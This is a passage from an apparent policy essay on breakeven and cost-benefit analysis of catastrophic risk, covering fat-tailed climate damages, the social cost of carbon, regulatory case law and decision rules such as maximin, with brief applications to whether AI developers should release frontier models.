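In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), Robert Pindyck of MIT showed that a fat tail doesn't always strengthen the case for action. He compared two distributions of warming by the end of the century, both with about a 10 percent chance of more than 4.5 °C. The thin-tailed one gives a 0.7 percent chance of more than 10 °C, and the fat-tailed one gives a 4 percent chance. Pindyck assumed that warming of *T* degrees divides consumption by 1 + *T*, so 10 °C would destroy 91 percent of consumption, compared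 with 19 percent in Nordhaus's model. With *η* at 2, marginal utility is (1 + *T*)².

He then assumed that marginal utility stops rising at some temperature. His formulas give the following averages, where a higher number means preventing warming is worth more.

| Marginal utility stops rising at | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10 °C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20 °C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
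| 100 °C | 13.0 | 63 |
| Never | 13 | Infinite |

With a cap at 5 °C, the thin tail makes the stronger case for cutting emissions because it puts more probability on moderately bad outcomes. It gives a 22 percent chance of warming above 3 °C, compared with 16 percent for the fat tail. Pindyck concluded that policymakers learn little from knowing only whether a distribution has a fat tail. But the right-hand column illustrates Weitzman's complaint, because its values don't converge as the cap rises, so anyone who believes in the fat tail still has to justify a particular cap.

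Pindyck, Nordhaus and Weitzman disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Pindyck agreed that a fat tail calls for a stronger response if extreme outcomes are the only concern, and that no data could show which distribution is right. He also thought that if warming above 10 °C were reasonably possible and clearly catastrophic, governments should act quickly without waiting for a debate about utility functions. Nordhaus found no "loaded gun" of strong tail dominance, but he considered tail events sometimes extremely important and named asteroids and "robotic enslavement" among the possibilities to watch. Weitzman admitted that he did not know how much more caution his theorem called for, and he described himself in Weitzman (2011) as more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. When the tail is fat, the expected loss depends on where the calculation stops counting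 extreme outcomes, so the estimate is only as credible as the reasons for stopping there.

### Several catastrophes at once

Pindyck raised another difficulty. A society that would pay 10 percent of its income to avert any one of twelve possible catastrophes cannot pay 120 percent to avert them all.

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that projects to avert catastrophes can each pass a breakeven test even when society should not undertake all of them. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a known future date unless society averts them. Averting either one costs 35 percent of consumption, both now and at that date. With *η*, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, at 2, society would pay up to 40 percent to avert one while the other remains, so each project passes on its own. But once society has paid for the first, averting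 the second is worth only 33 percent of the remaining consumption, less than the 35 percent it costs, so society does best by averting only one.

The second catastrophe makes it more valuable to avert the first, because people who expect to be poorer have more to lose from a further fall. If the first were the only threat, society would pay just 33 percent to avert it. But paying to avert one catastrophe also makes people poorer, so the next sacrifice hurts more. As a result, even ranking catastrophes by benefit and cost can mislead. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes in which society would choose the first if it could avert only one, but does best by averting only the second and third.

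They also tried rough numbers for seven real threats. A climate catastrophe had a 0.4 percent chance of happening each year and would cut consumption by 20 percent on average. With *η* at 2, averting it was worth 4.8 percent of consumption and cost 4 percent, so it was worth averting on its own. But the best plan was to avert five of the threats, leaving out climate and earthquakes. With *η* at 4, the best plan included climate and left out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck stressed that these inputs were speculative. They also had to assume that no catastrophe had too fat a tail, since otherwise expected welfare would not exist and the plans could not be compared.

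The problem is serious only when the sacrifices are large compared with the whole economy, or when there are very many of them. Delaying one AI model would probably cost far too little to matter, but halting all frontier development might cost enough.

### The social cost of carbon

While economists argued about infinite losses, US agencies needed a figure for the social cost of carbon to use in their regulatory impact analyses. The social cost of carbon is the estimated damage, in dollars, from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. It is closely related to a breakeven value, because a rule that costs $50 for each ton it prevents and has no other effects breaks even when the social cost of carbon is $50.

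Before 2010, agencies chose their own figures for the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. A rule the Department of Transportation proposed in 2008 used $7 and tested values from $0 to $14. Some earlier analyses had left out the benefit of cutting emissions, an approach a federal appeals court rejected in 2007. The *Technical Support Document* (2010) from the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon replaced the agencies' figures with four common values for a ton emitted in 2010: $5, $21, $35 and $65. The first three were averages at discount rates of 5, 3 and 2.5 percent. The fourth was the 95th percentile at 3 percent, which the group included to represent worse outcomes in the tail.

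The averages came from three models with equal weight, and each treated catastrophe differently:

- DICE, Nordhaus's model, added an expected cost of catastrophe based on a survey of experts.
- PAGE gave catastrophe a probability that rose with temperature above an uncertain threshold.
- FUND left out extreme climate scenarios, which its creator Richard Tol called "big unknowns".

An agency that used the central value of $21 therefore accepted a particular mix of these judgments, even though no one could tell that from the number alone. The choice of discount rate involved another hidden judgment, because a high rate gave the hottest futures very little weight before anyone had considered how likely they were. At a rate of 5 percent, about 80 percent of the DICE value came from damage in years with no more than 3 °C of warming. At 2.5 percent, the share was about 45 percent.

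The $65 value was a sensible warning, but a 95th percentile shows only where the worst 5 percent of outcomes begin. In the chemical plant example with *α* at ½, raising the largest loss the analyst counts from $10 trillion to $1 quadrillion moves the 95th percentile from about $280 billion to about $380 billion. The average loss increases tenfold, from $99 billion to $999 billion.

The estimate later changed substantially. The central figure for a ton emitted in 2020 was $26 in the 2010 document and $43 in the 2013 update, which used newer versions of the same models. During President Trump's first term, agencies counted only damage within the United States and used discount rates of 3 and 7 percent, which reduced the figure to between $1 and $7. That drop came from decisions about whose losses count and how much the future matters, not from any discovery about the climate. In 2021 the Biden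 administration set the figure at $51, roughly the 2013 value adjusted for inflation. In 2023 the EPA adopted $190, using new damage estimates and a 2 percent rate.

### Prices that start from a target

The UK government stopped estimating damage for this purpose in 2009. It now starts from its targets for cutting emissions, which follow from an international goal for limiting warming, and estimates the cost of meeting them.

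Suppose that a country must cut its emissions by 100 million tons. One measure could cut 40 million tons at £20 a ton, a second another 40 million at £90, and a third another 40 million at £240. The cheapest plan uses all of the first two measures and half of the third, so the carbon price is £240, the cost of the last ton needed. Officials then use that price to judge other policies. A road scheme that adds emissions has to be worth at least £240 for each extra ton, because the country would have to cut another ton elsewhere. In 2021 the UK government published a central value of £241 for a ton emitted in 2020, with a range of 50 percent either side.

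Working from a chosen target avoids estimating both the damage curve and the tail of the temperature distribution, but only because someone considered them when choosing the target. Farber quotes two climate economists who would make that judgment openly, by setting a carbon price high enough to make people comfortable that warming will never get close to 6 °C. They give no probability for 6 °C and treat it as an outcome to keep as unlikely as feasible. Their approach resembles the rules for choosing without probabilities, such as maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst case.

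A price built this way also falls when clean technology becomes cheaper, even though a ton of carbon dioxide does as much harm as before. And a target set without considering the cost could be far too strict or too lax. One way to check the target is to treat the price as a breakeven value. Cutting the last ton is worthwhile only if a ton does at least £240 of harm, and someone who finds that much harm implausible has reason to question the target. A developer that sets a maximum tolerable risk for an AI model and then looks for the cheapest safeguards that meet it could check its limit in the same way.

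### Removing the number

On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14154, which disbanded the interagency working group and withdrew its estimates. The order criticised the estimates as politicised and poorly grounded in science. That May, OMB told agencies to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions only where the law plainly requires it. The EPA followed this approach in its 2026 analysis of looser rules for oil and gas wells, reporting the added emissions only as quantities.

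The critics had a point, since a figure that can go from $7 or less to $190 in about three years, mostly because officials changed their assumptions, is not an ordinary measurement. Martin and Pindyck, who support taking climate catastrophe seriously, also complained that the studies behind such estimates generally concentrated on likely outcomes and neglected catastrophic ones. But when an agency adds up the dollar benefits and costs of a rule, emissions with no dollar value count as zero, even though the document may discuss them elsewhere and an official may take them into account. That is lower than even the lowest of the 2010 estimates, which was $5.

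An agency that distrusts every estimate could report a breakeven value instead. Suppose repealing a rule would save companies $100 million and add two million tons of carbon dioxide. The repeal breaks even if each ton does $50 of harm. Its benefits would exceed its costs at the central value from 2010, but not at the one from 2023. The agency would not have to endorse either value, but anyone who approved the repeal on economic grounds would be accepting that a ton does less than $50 of harm, including its contribution to the worst outcomes.

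## Objections to breakeven analysis and the replies

Even with a breakeven value for carbon, somebody still has to judge whether the true harm is above or below it. Supporters of the method rely on four claims, all of which critics have attacked. Supporters say that officials who cannot estimate a risk can still set bounds on it, and that harms with known values help in judging harms without them. They also say that the right question is whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs, and that officials who must state a breakeven value will rely less on hunches.

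### Bounds on a risk nobody can estimate

Sunstein thinks breakeven analysis works best when an agency can find an upper or lower bound on the missing quantity. In *Breaking Bad*, a response to Sunstein's lecture on the subject, Farber (2014) doubted that agencies can do this reliably. Agencies use the method when they are too unsure to give a single estimate, and Farber thought it optimistic to expect the same officials to judge the extremes well. Agencies had failed to foresee that terrorists might fly jets into buildings, that a deep-water oil rig might blow out, and that a tsunami might cause a nuclear meltdown.

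Farber blamed this partly on psychology. Members of a close-knit group tend to settle on a shared view and ignore evidence against it. People are also optimistic and give too little weight to large future losses. An agency that has approved similar projects for years without a disaster may conclude that the risk is negligible. Farber suspected that OIRA has the same weaknesses, because much of its work is restraining agencies it considers overzealous.

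Statistics can correct some of these mistakes. After the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the Department of the Interior wrote new safety rules for deep-water drilling. *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (Masur and Posner, 2016) reports that the department counted 4,123 deep-water wells and one catastrophic spill. Before 2010, the record was therefore about 4,100 wells and no such spill. As Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out about laboratory infections, a clean record of *n* cases is compatible with any rate up to about 3/*n*, which here is 1 in 1,370 wells. BP's costs had reached $42.2 billion by early 2013, so the expected loss could have been as high as $31 million a well. An official who took the clean record to mean zero risk would have seen no benefit in preventing a spill. With the 2010 spill included, the estimated loss is about $10 million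 a well, well within the $31 million bound.

This bound covers only the probability of a spill, though. An official could not have inferred from a record of 4,100 safe wells that a spill might cost $42 billion. The calculation also treats all wells as alike, which Masur and Posner criticised in the department's own estimate.

Farber also objected that breakeven analysis can mislead even when the bounds are right. Suppose a rule costs $100 million and has a 95 percent chance of preventing $20 million of harm and a 5 percent chance of preventing $10 billion. The benefit is very probably below the breakeven point, but on average it is $519 million, more than five times the cost. An official who asks only whether the rule will probably pay for itself would reject it.

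Sunstein can correctly reply that this official has misused the method, since the formula uses an average and Sunstein asks for bounds on expected values. But this makes the method much less convenient, because the official has to judge an average that depends mostly on the outcomes people understand least and, if the tail is fat, on where the calculation stops. Similarly, a developer that considers its model "probably safe" has not shown that the risk is below breakeven, because the breakeven probability of a catastrophe may be far below one half.

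### Comparing values that measure different things

When an agency cannot find bounds, Sunstein suggests comparing the unquantified benefit with something that already has a dollar value. He thinks it would be extravagant to value the dignity of wheelchair access above a human life. Farber objected that these amounts measure different things. The value of a statistical life comes largely from the extra pay that workers demand for slightly riskier jobs. The public may want wheelchair access because it considers equal access fair, and a roofer's extra pay for working at a height cannot show how much that fairness is worth to millions of people.

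The comparisons also depend heavily on their wording. Sunstein finds it hard to believe that a modest improvement in water quality could be worth as much as a life. Farber asked instead whether people should be willing to pay about 25 cents, the price of one cigarette, to keep a gallon of a nasty pollutant out of a lake. Sunstein's doubt and a yes to Farber's question each seem reasonable alone, but they conflict. If ten factories each discharge 12,000 gallons a day, paying 25 cents a gallon comes to almost $11 million a year, more than the $9 million that agencies then used for a statistical life.

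One way to meet the objection is to ask the people who hold the value whether they would pay their share of the breakeven amount. In Sunstein's wheelchair example, dignity had to be worth $50 million for the rule to break even, or 20 cents for each of roughly 250 million American adults. This method at least puts the question of fairness to everyone who cares about it. But most people would agree to pay 20 cents for almost any good cause, and they might not notice that a thousand such causes would cost them $200. It is safer to express the amount in several ways and to trust the comparison only if the answers agree.

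The value assigned to a harm can sometimes be badly wrong without affecting the decision. Farber saw no particular reason to trust the Department of Justice's figure for the prison rape rule, but even a large error in it would not have changed the decision. The loss of a free society or of humanity's future is harder to value, because the possible error is much larger and no similar loss has an agreed price.

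### Rules that pass too easily

The prison rule passed its breakeven test so easily that several commenters urged the department to make it stricter. The department refused, partly because states might not fully carry out stricter standards or might ignore them. Farber found these reasons weak, since a state that ignores a standard avoids its costs as well as losing its benefits. He thought the breakeven test had made it easier to refuse because it compared the rule only with having no rule. Agencies are supposed to choose the option with the largest net benefits, and a rule can pass by a wide margin even when a stricter one would do much more good.

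An agency can avoid this problem by calculating a breakeven point for each addition to a rule. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the figures needed to do this for its 2015 rule on preventive controls in food facilities. According to FDA's *FSMA Final Rulemaking for Current Good Manufacturing Practice and Hazard Analysis*, the foods covered by the rule cause about 903,000 illnesses a year at a cost of $2.2 billion, or roughly $2,400 each. The rule would cost domestic facilities $382 million a year. The agency concluded that the rule had to prevent 157,000 of these illnesses a year, or 17 percent, to break even.

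The FDA added several requirements after its first proposal. Dividing the cost of each by about $2,400 gives the number of additional illnesses it must prevent to break even.

| Part of the rule | Cost per year | Illnesses it must prevent per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original proposal | $206 million | 85,000 |
| Checks on suppliers | $64 million | 26,000 |
| Product testing | $41 million | 17,000 |
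| Staff education and training | $35 million | 14,000 |
| Checks for adulteration done for profit | $21 million | 9,000 |
| Environmental monitoring | $15 million | 6,000 |
| Whole rule | $382 million | 157,000 |

Unless product testing would prevent at least 17,000 illnesses that the other measures miss, the agency should drop it, even if the rule as a whole easily breaks even. The agency can use the same calculation to decide whether a stricter requirement is worth adding. The result depends somewhat on the order in which the agency evaluates the measures, because checks on suppliers might stop contamination that testing would otherwise have caught.

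The Regulatory Review defends this rule as a successful use of breakeven analysis. That seems right, because it is easier to argue about whether a rule will prevent 17 percent of illnesses than about an unspecified benefit. Food Safety News (2015) published a critic who thought the new food rules would achieve little, while scholars quoted in Center for Progressive Reform's *Benefits of food safety rules much greater than even the FDA suggests* thought the agency had understated the benefits. Each side could say whether it expected the rule to prevent more or less than 17 percent of illnesses.

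However, Congress had ordered the FDA to issue such a rule, so the calculation could explain the decision but could hardly have reversed it. The 17 percent figure also excludes $820 million a year in costs to foreign facilities. If those costs were counted in full, the rule would have had to prevent about 493,000 illnesses, or 55 percent of the total. American shoppers probably pay some of the foreign costs through higher prices, so a fair figure for the United States is between 17 and 55 percent.

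### A best guess instead of a breakeven point

Masur and Posner call the breakeven calculation "idle". They argue that an agency issuing a rule must believe that the benefits exceed the costs, so it should publish the estimate behind that belief, even if the estimate is a guess.

Agencies seldom quantify all of a rule's costs and benefits. Masur and Posner examined all 106 major rules issued from 2010 to 2013 and found that agencies had done so for only two. For another 48, agencies quantified some of the costs and some of the benefits. They quantified no benefits for 36 rules, no costs for nine, and neither for the remaining 11. They cited missing data or inadequate models in 77 cases, and claimed in only nine that an effect was impossible to quantify in principle.

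Some of the missing data would have been easy to collect. The Department of Homeland Security said it could not estimate how long relatives of US citizens waited abroad for decisions on their immigration waivers, although it processed the waivers itself. Masur and Posner suspect that agencies sometimes prefer to give no estimate because a low one would embarrass them and any estimate would give opponents something to attack.

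Masur and Posner illustrate their alternative with a factory where 100 workers are exposed to a suspect chemical. Masks would cost $1 million. No one has studied the chemical's effect on people, but an experienced official guesses that each worker has a 1 percent chance of dying from it and that half of them will get headaches. At $6 million per statistical life, the masks are worth about $6 million. Masur and Posner would have the agency publish this guess, say how confident it is, and plan how to test it. If the guess turns out to be much too high, they would have the agency change or repeal the rule. OIRA could also keep track of which agencies guess well.

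This proposal improves on a bare breakeven figure, but the figure is still useful. The masks break even if the risk of death is about 1 in 600 per worker, so the official's guess of 1 in 100 could be six times too high and the rule would still be worthwhile. If the breakeven risk had been 1 in 110, the same guess would have been poor support for the rule. When an agency publishes only its guess, readers have to work out for themselves how large an error would change the decision.

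Published guesses can also change a great deal. When the FDA proposed its companion rule on fresh produce, it estimated that the rule would prevent about 1.75 million illnesses a year, according to the Center for Progressive Reform. Its estimate for the final rule was 331,964, Food Safety News reported. Changes to the rule may explain some of the difference. Masur and Posner could fairly answer that estimates should be revised in this way, although a figure like 331,964 looks more precise than the evidence could support.

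Breakeven analysis works best when results come in quickly. For a school lunch rule that cost $3.2 billion, officials could find out within a year how many children threw the healthier food away. Officials get much less evidence about rare catastrophes. If an official thinks the yearly chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, ten years without one will lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50 percent to 49.8 percent. Nobody can observe how often released models cause catastrophes before deciding whether to release the first dangerous one, but evaluators can learn faster by testing parts of the estimate, such as how often a model's safeguards fail.

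### Guesswork in financial rules

Some critics doubt that quantified analysis constrains decision-makers. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation*, Coates (2015) examined six financial rules, including higher capital requirements for banks and the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' trading for their own profit. He concluded that the costs and benefits of such rules can be no more than "guesstimated". Finance is so central to the economy that the analyst may need a model of the whole economy. People also change their behaviour in response to a rule, and the relationships in past data may no longer hold by the time it takes effect. Coates expected that court review of such analyses would mostly encourage agencies to disguise their discretionary choices.

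Breakeven analysis can be abused in the same way. In Sunstein's example of a financial meltdown, the required reduction in risk ranged from 1 in 75 to 1 in 73,000, so an official could make it look hard or easy to achieve by choosing which figure to report.

Sunstein answered Coates in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*. He argued that many financial rules are fairly ordinary and that the Treasury had analysed the costs and benefits of its rules for years. Environmental regulators had faced similar doubts in the 1970s and had since learned to produce useful estimates. Nor does an agency have to treat every expert's figure as equally plausible. Sunstein called the alternative, professional judgment, a potential black box and pointed out that such judgment, generally without disciplined analysis, had helped to produce the financial crisis. He admitted that even a breakeven analysis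 might not be realistic for some rules, which would leave regulators with only a conditional justification.

That admission concedes much of what Coates argued, and Coates does not reject the method entirely. He values costs and benefits as a way of thinking about policy, and quantification as a long-term research goal. Both doubt that judges should oversee the calculations. They disagree mainly about how soon the estimates will be reliable enough to use. AI developers have had much less time to gather data than environmental regulators, who could draw on decades of data about pollution and disease. Data on one generation of models may also be a poor guide to the next, so Coates's warning about unstable relationships seems to apply especially well to AI.

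Nobody has good evidence on whether breakeven analysis improves decisions. Farber noted that Sunstein cited no experiment comparing the method with others, and no study checking whether rules that passed later produced the required benefits. But Farber's list of biases mostly describes what could go wrong, and he called his conclusion tentative. An official who is overconfident when using breakeven analysis might be just as overconfident without it. Sunstein hopes that others will dispute the assumptions, but this requires the official to publish them and someone outside the agency to be able to check them.

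### What the courts demand

Private parties generally cannot sue an agency for violating the executive orders on cost-benefit analysis. Courts therefore judge each rule mostly by the statute that authorizes it and by a general ban on arbitrary decisions.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has to consider how some of its rules affect efficiency, competition and capital formation. In 2010, it required companies to include certain shareholders' board candidates in their voting materials. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the rule in *Business Roundtable v. S.E.C.* (2011). The law firm Perkins Coie reports that the court called the rule arbitrary because the SEC had not adequately assessed its economic effects. *Case Updates* (2011), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, one of the groups that sued, quotes the court's complaint that the SEC had "inconsistently and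 opportunistically framed the costs and benefits". The court also faulted the SEC for failing to quantify costs adequately.

Courts have been more lenient since then. In 2013, the D.C. Circuit accepted a Commodity Futures Trading Commission rule whose benefits the agency had not quantified. The court explained, in a passage that Sunstein quotes, that the law "does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". Congress can demand rigorous quantitative analysis, but it had not done so in that case. That same year, according to Coates, a federal judge held that the SEC did not have to quantify the benefits of a rule that Congress had ordered for humanitarian reasons.

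Congress had told the EPA to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary", and the agency made that finding without considering cost. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the agency had to consider cost, though it did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis. Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency* explains the ruling by quoting the Court's view that agencies have long treated cost as "a centrally relevant factor".

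The decision also defined cost broadly. Legal Planet's *Mercury Rising* (2015) quotes its statement that "any disadvantage could be termed a cost", including harm that a regulation does to people's health. By that definition, a government that blocks an AI model should count the medical advances it delays as well as the developer's lost sales.

In the mercury case, compliance would cost $9.6 billion a year. The EPA had put a dollar value on only one benefit of lower mercury emissions, which was less harm to the intelligence of children whose mothers ate contaminated freshwater fish while pregnant. It estimated that the rule would save 511 IQ points, worth about $5 million. The equipment that removes mercury also removes fine particles, and counting that reduction brought the total benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion. But the agency had not relied on that analysis when it adopted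 the rule, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

Masur and Posner argue that the EPA should also have guessed at the other benefits of reducing mercury, which might have saved the rule in court. For example, they suppose that mercury gives each of 16.7 million exposed adults a 1 in 50,000 chance of a fatal heart attack each year. The rule would cut mercury by about 2 percent and so prevent about seven deaths a year, worth roughly $50 million. That is ten times the benefit to children, but only half a percent of the rule's cost.

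To break even at the EPA's value of $7.4 million per life, the rule would have to prevent about 1,300 fatal heart attacks a year. Since it removes only 2 percent of the mercury, mercury would have to be killing some 65,000 of those adults every year, almost 200 times as many as Masur and Posner supposed. Counting other effects on health and wildlife would lower the number of deaths required, but the benefits of reducing mercury would still have to be enormous, and the economic case for the rule depended on the fine particles.

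### When unquantified means zero

Some economists would count an unquantified benefit as zero. Robert Hahn did so for dozens of rules in a well-known study. He argued that this gives agencies an incentive to produce numbers, and that any other value would be arbitrary. Masur and Posner reply that zero is usually more arbitrary than an official's guess, because people often know it is wrong. In a 1995 rule on waste incinerators, the EPA could not put a dollar value on lower emissions of dioxin, lead, mercury and cadmium, but all four are poisonous, so reducing them was worth something. An incentive to produce numbers also does little good when an agency cannot get the information at a reasonable cost.

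An agency that describes a benefit only in words can end up treating it as zero, as with carbon emissions. The Regulatory Review warns that this will skew the analysis towards effects with dollar values. Officials may also treat an effect described in words as decisive, and outsiders cannot tell why. Masur and Posner could study only the rules that agencies issued, so they could not count those that officials abandoned because the benefits had not been quantified. A former member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told them, though they could not verify it, that people had thought the commission biased its analysis against regulation by refusing to quantify any benefits except those to human health.

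In its January 2026 analysis of a rule on gas turbines, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on a major benefit, the health gains from reducing fine particles and ozone. It argued that its earlier estimates had conveyed too much certainty. Critics objected that the agency would still count companies' spending on pollution controls in dollars.

The mercury rule shows how much such an omission can matter. Without a value for the fine particles, the rule would appear to cost $9.6 billion a year for a benefit of $5 million. But it breaks even if the reduction in particles is worth about $9.6 billion, roughly a quarter of the EPA's lowest estimate for all the benefits. Someone should therefore support the rule on economic grounds unless they think that estimate was more than about four times too high, a view they would have to defend with evidence about how fine particles affect people's health.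 Leaving the benefit out lets an official reject the rule without offering that evidence.

When a developer decides whether to release a frontier model, the bias instead favors release, because the harm is the effect that hasn't been quantified. If the developer counts that harm as zero, almost any model that people will pay for passes the test.

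## Decision rules that do without probabilities

A developer that can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe can still account for the harm by using a decision rule that needs no probability. Sunstein, who defends breakeven analysis, looks to such rules when the uncertainty is severe enough. In *We simply do not know* (2024), he considers decisions under ambiguity, which he calls Knightian uncertainty. Suppose a technology would bring $900 million in benefits and might cause a wide range of exceptionally serious harms, but nobody knows how likely they are. An analyst can still calculate a breakeven probability, but has no estimate to compare it with.

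### Four rules and one table

In this example, a developer has three options, and the model is either harmless (the good state) or able to cause a catastrophe (the bad state). The payoffs below are invented. An option's regret in each state is how far its payoff falls short of the best payoff available in that state.

| Option | Payoff, good state | Payoff, bad state | Regret, good state | Regret, bad state |
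|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −1,000 | 0 | 990 |
| Restricted release | 60 | −200 | 40 | 190 |
| Delay | 20 | −10 | 80 | 0 |

Under *maximin*, the developer chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which here is delay. The developer only has to rank the three worst outcomes, so it can use the rule even if nobody can say how many times worse the −1,000 outcome is than the −200 one. This is an advantage when the size of a loss is as hard to measure as its probability. But payoffs in the good state don't affect the choice, so the developer would still have to delay if a successful release were worth a million.

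Under *minimax regret*, the developer chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regrets are 990 for release, 190 for restricted release and 80 for delay, so the developer again delays. Missed opportunities do affect the choice under this rule. If release were worth 300 in the good state instead of 100, the largest regret would be 240 for restricted release and 280 for delay, and the developer would choose restricted release. This switch is strange, because full release still has the largest regret by far and the developer has learned nothing new about the other two options.

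A *safe minimum standard* excludes any option that could lead to an unacceptable outcome, and the remaining options are then compared as usual. With a floor of −300, the developer can't choose full release and has to compare restricted release with delay. Restricted release is better if the probability of the bad state is below about 17 percent. Any floor between −1,000 and −200 excludes only full release, so the exact floor doesn't matter much. The rule also has some support from experiments on how people think a society should distribute its goods. *We simply do not know* cites research by Frohlich and Oppenheimer in which most people wanted to maximise average welfare as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum.

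Farber describes a variant that limits the odds of specified bad outcomes instead of forbidding them. In practice a floor probably has to take this form, because almost any option could conceivably end below −300 and a strict floor would rule it out. But someone then has to estimate the odds, which many AI developers avoid by setting capability thresholds instead. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that some developers treat these thresholds as tripwires for not releasing a model, and that developers often leave out a safety margin for errors in the assessment.

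*Alpha-maxmin* is a compromise between hope and fear. The developer gives the worst outcome a weight *α* between 0 and 1, gives the best outcome the remaining weight, and chooses the option with the highest score. The scores are

- release: 100 − 1,100*α*
- restricted release: 60 − 260*α*
- delay: 20 − 30*α*

Release scores highest when *α* is below about 0.048, restricted release when *α* is between about 0.048 and 0.174, and delay when *α* is higher. Maximin is the special case in which *α* is 1.

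### A weight in place of a probability

If the developer has a probability *p* for the bad state, the expected payoff of release is 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 100 − 1,100*p*. For restricted release it is 60 − 260*p*, and for delay 20 − 30*p*. These are the alpha-maxmin scores with *p* in place of *α*, so both methods have the same two breakeven points at which the developer switches options. Someone using alpha-maxmin must therefore still judge where *α* lies relative to those points.

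The same arithmetic offers a check on maximin. A developer that delays because of maximin makes the choice it would make if it thought the probability of catastrophe was above 17 percent, though it may not think so. If its staff would find 17 percent absurdly high, they should ask why they are acting as if the probability were higher still.

The probability of catastrophe is a claim about the world, while *α* expresses an attitude, so two people with the same evidence can reasonably choose different values of *α*. Farber considers this a strength. Officials have to decide which best and worst cases to consider and how pessimistic to be, and he thinks politicians and the public can understand those questions. Technical analysis by experts can hide the same value judgments. The subjectivity of *α* is also a weakness, because no test or accident record could show that an *α* of 0.1 was wrong,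 whereas evidence could count against a claim that the probability of catastrophe is below 5 percent.

Farber's response to Sunstein's lecture also compared alpha-maxmin with breakeven analysis. Farber noted that the two methods give the same answer if all the plausible outcomes are on one side of the breakeven point. If they are on both sides, he thought alpha-maxmin handles the conflict more openly, and that its results depend less on how wide a range the analyst chooses. The table only modestly supports the claim about range. With *α* at 0.03, the developer should release the model if the worst outcome of a release is −1,000 but restrict the release if it is −2,000, even though the developer's attitude to risk is the same.

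Alpha-maxmin is more useful when people know something about the probability. In its more general form, the developer takes the best and worst *expected* payoffs across all the probabilities it considers possible. Suppose everyone agrees the probability of the bad state is between 0.1 and 10 percent. Release is then best if *α* is below about 0.47, and restricted release is best otherwise. This range, though fairly wide, rules out delay even for a developer that gives all the weight to the worst case, because at 10 percent restricted release has an expected payoff of 34 and delay only 17.

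Another way to avoid estimating a probability is to treat all the states as equally likely, which philosophers call the principle of insufficient reason. With two states, delay has an expected payoff of 5, compared with −70 for restricted release and −450 for release. But an analyst could just as well describe five good states and one bad one. The bad state would then have a probability of 1 in 6, and restricted release would be slightly better than delay. That the ranking depends on how the states are described is a good reason to agree with Sunstein that the principle is essentially arbitrary.

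### When to plan for the worst

Sunstein has tried for two decades to say when a government should concentrate on the worst case. His *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gave three grounds for special precautions against catastrophe: people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss is, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and uncertainty, where probabilities are unknown, differs from risk, where they are known. Only the last is a reason to abandon expected values, since the other two are reasons to calculate them properly and act on them.

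His principle comes in several strengths, which Farber summarises. The weakest version only requires regulators to take highly unlikely catastrophes into account, so the developer would keep the bad state in the table. A stronger version adds a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance, and the size of the margin depends on its cost. If the developer counted every loss double, for instance, it would switch from release to restricted release at a probability of about 2.4 percent instead of 4.8, and to delay at about 9.5 percent instead of 17. The strongest version, maximin, is to identify the worst case and try to eliminate it.

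In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein argued that maximin is generally a bad idea for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, but that it becomes attractive under four conditions:

- The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
- They are highly improbable, but so bad that their expected cost is still large.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.
- The probability distribution may have a fat tail.

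Under the first two conditions, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits may already favour eliminating the worst case, so maximin adds little. The rule matters most when nobody can assign probabilities. In that case, Sunstein relies on an argument from the philosopher John Rawls.

Rawls thought maximin was reasonable in the special case where the chooser can't rely on any probabilities, cares very little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the other options. *We simply do not know* sets out the argument of the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who turned these conditions into a precautionary principle. Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. One leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without any idea of the odds, few people would risk being shot for an extra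 $50.

Critics call this trivial, since anyone would accept a tiny loss to avoid a catastrophe. Sunstein agrees that real decisions are rarely so easy. Gardiner thought that climate change met Rawls's conditions because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein replies that nobody can claim to care very little about much higher energy prices and the poverty they would probably cause. The same problem arises in the table, where delay gives up 80 of the 100 that release would bring in the good state. That loss would matter to patients waiting for a drug that the model might help to discover, and to the developer's shareholders.

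Sunstein therefore replaces Rawls's condition with a rough comparison. He asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much the decision-maker would lose by avoiding it. He imagines a new technology that would bring annual net benefits of $2 billion at best and a loss of $10 million at worst. Under maximin, the government should ban it. Sunstein thinks the government might reasonably refuse to do so, and breakeven analysis shows why. If those are the only two outcomes, a ban is worthwhile only if the probability of the loss is above 99.5 percent. An official can see that this threshold is very high without knowing the actual probability.

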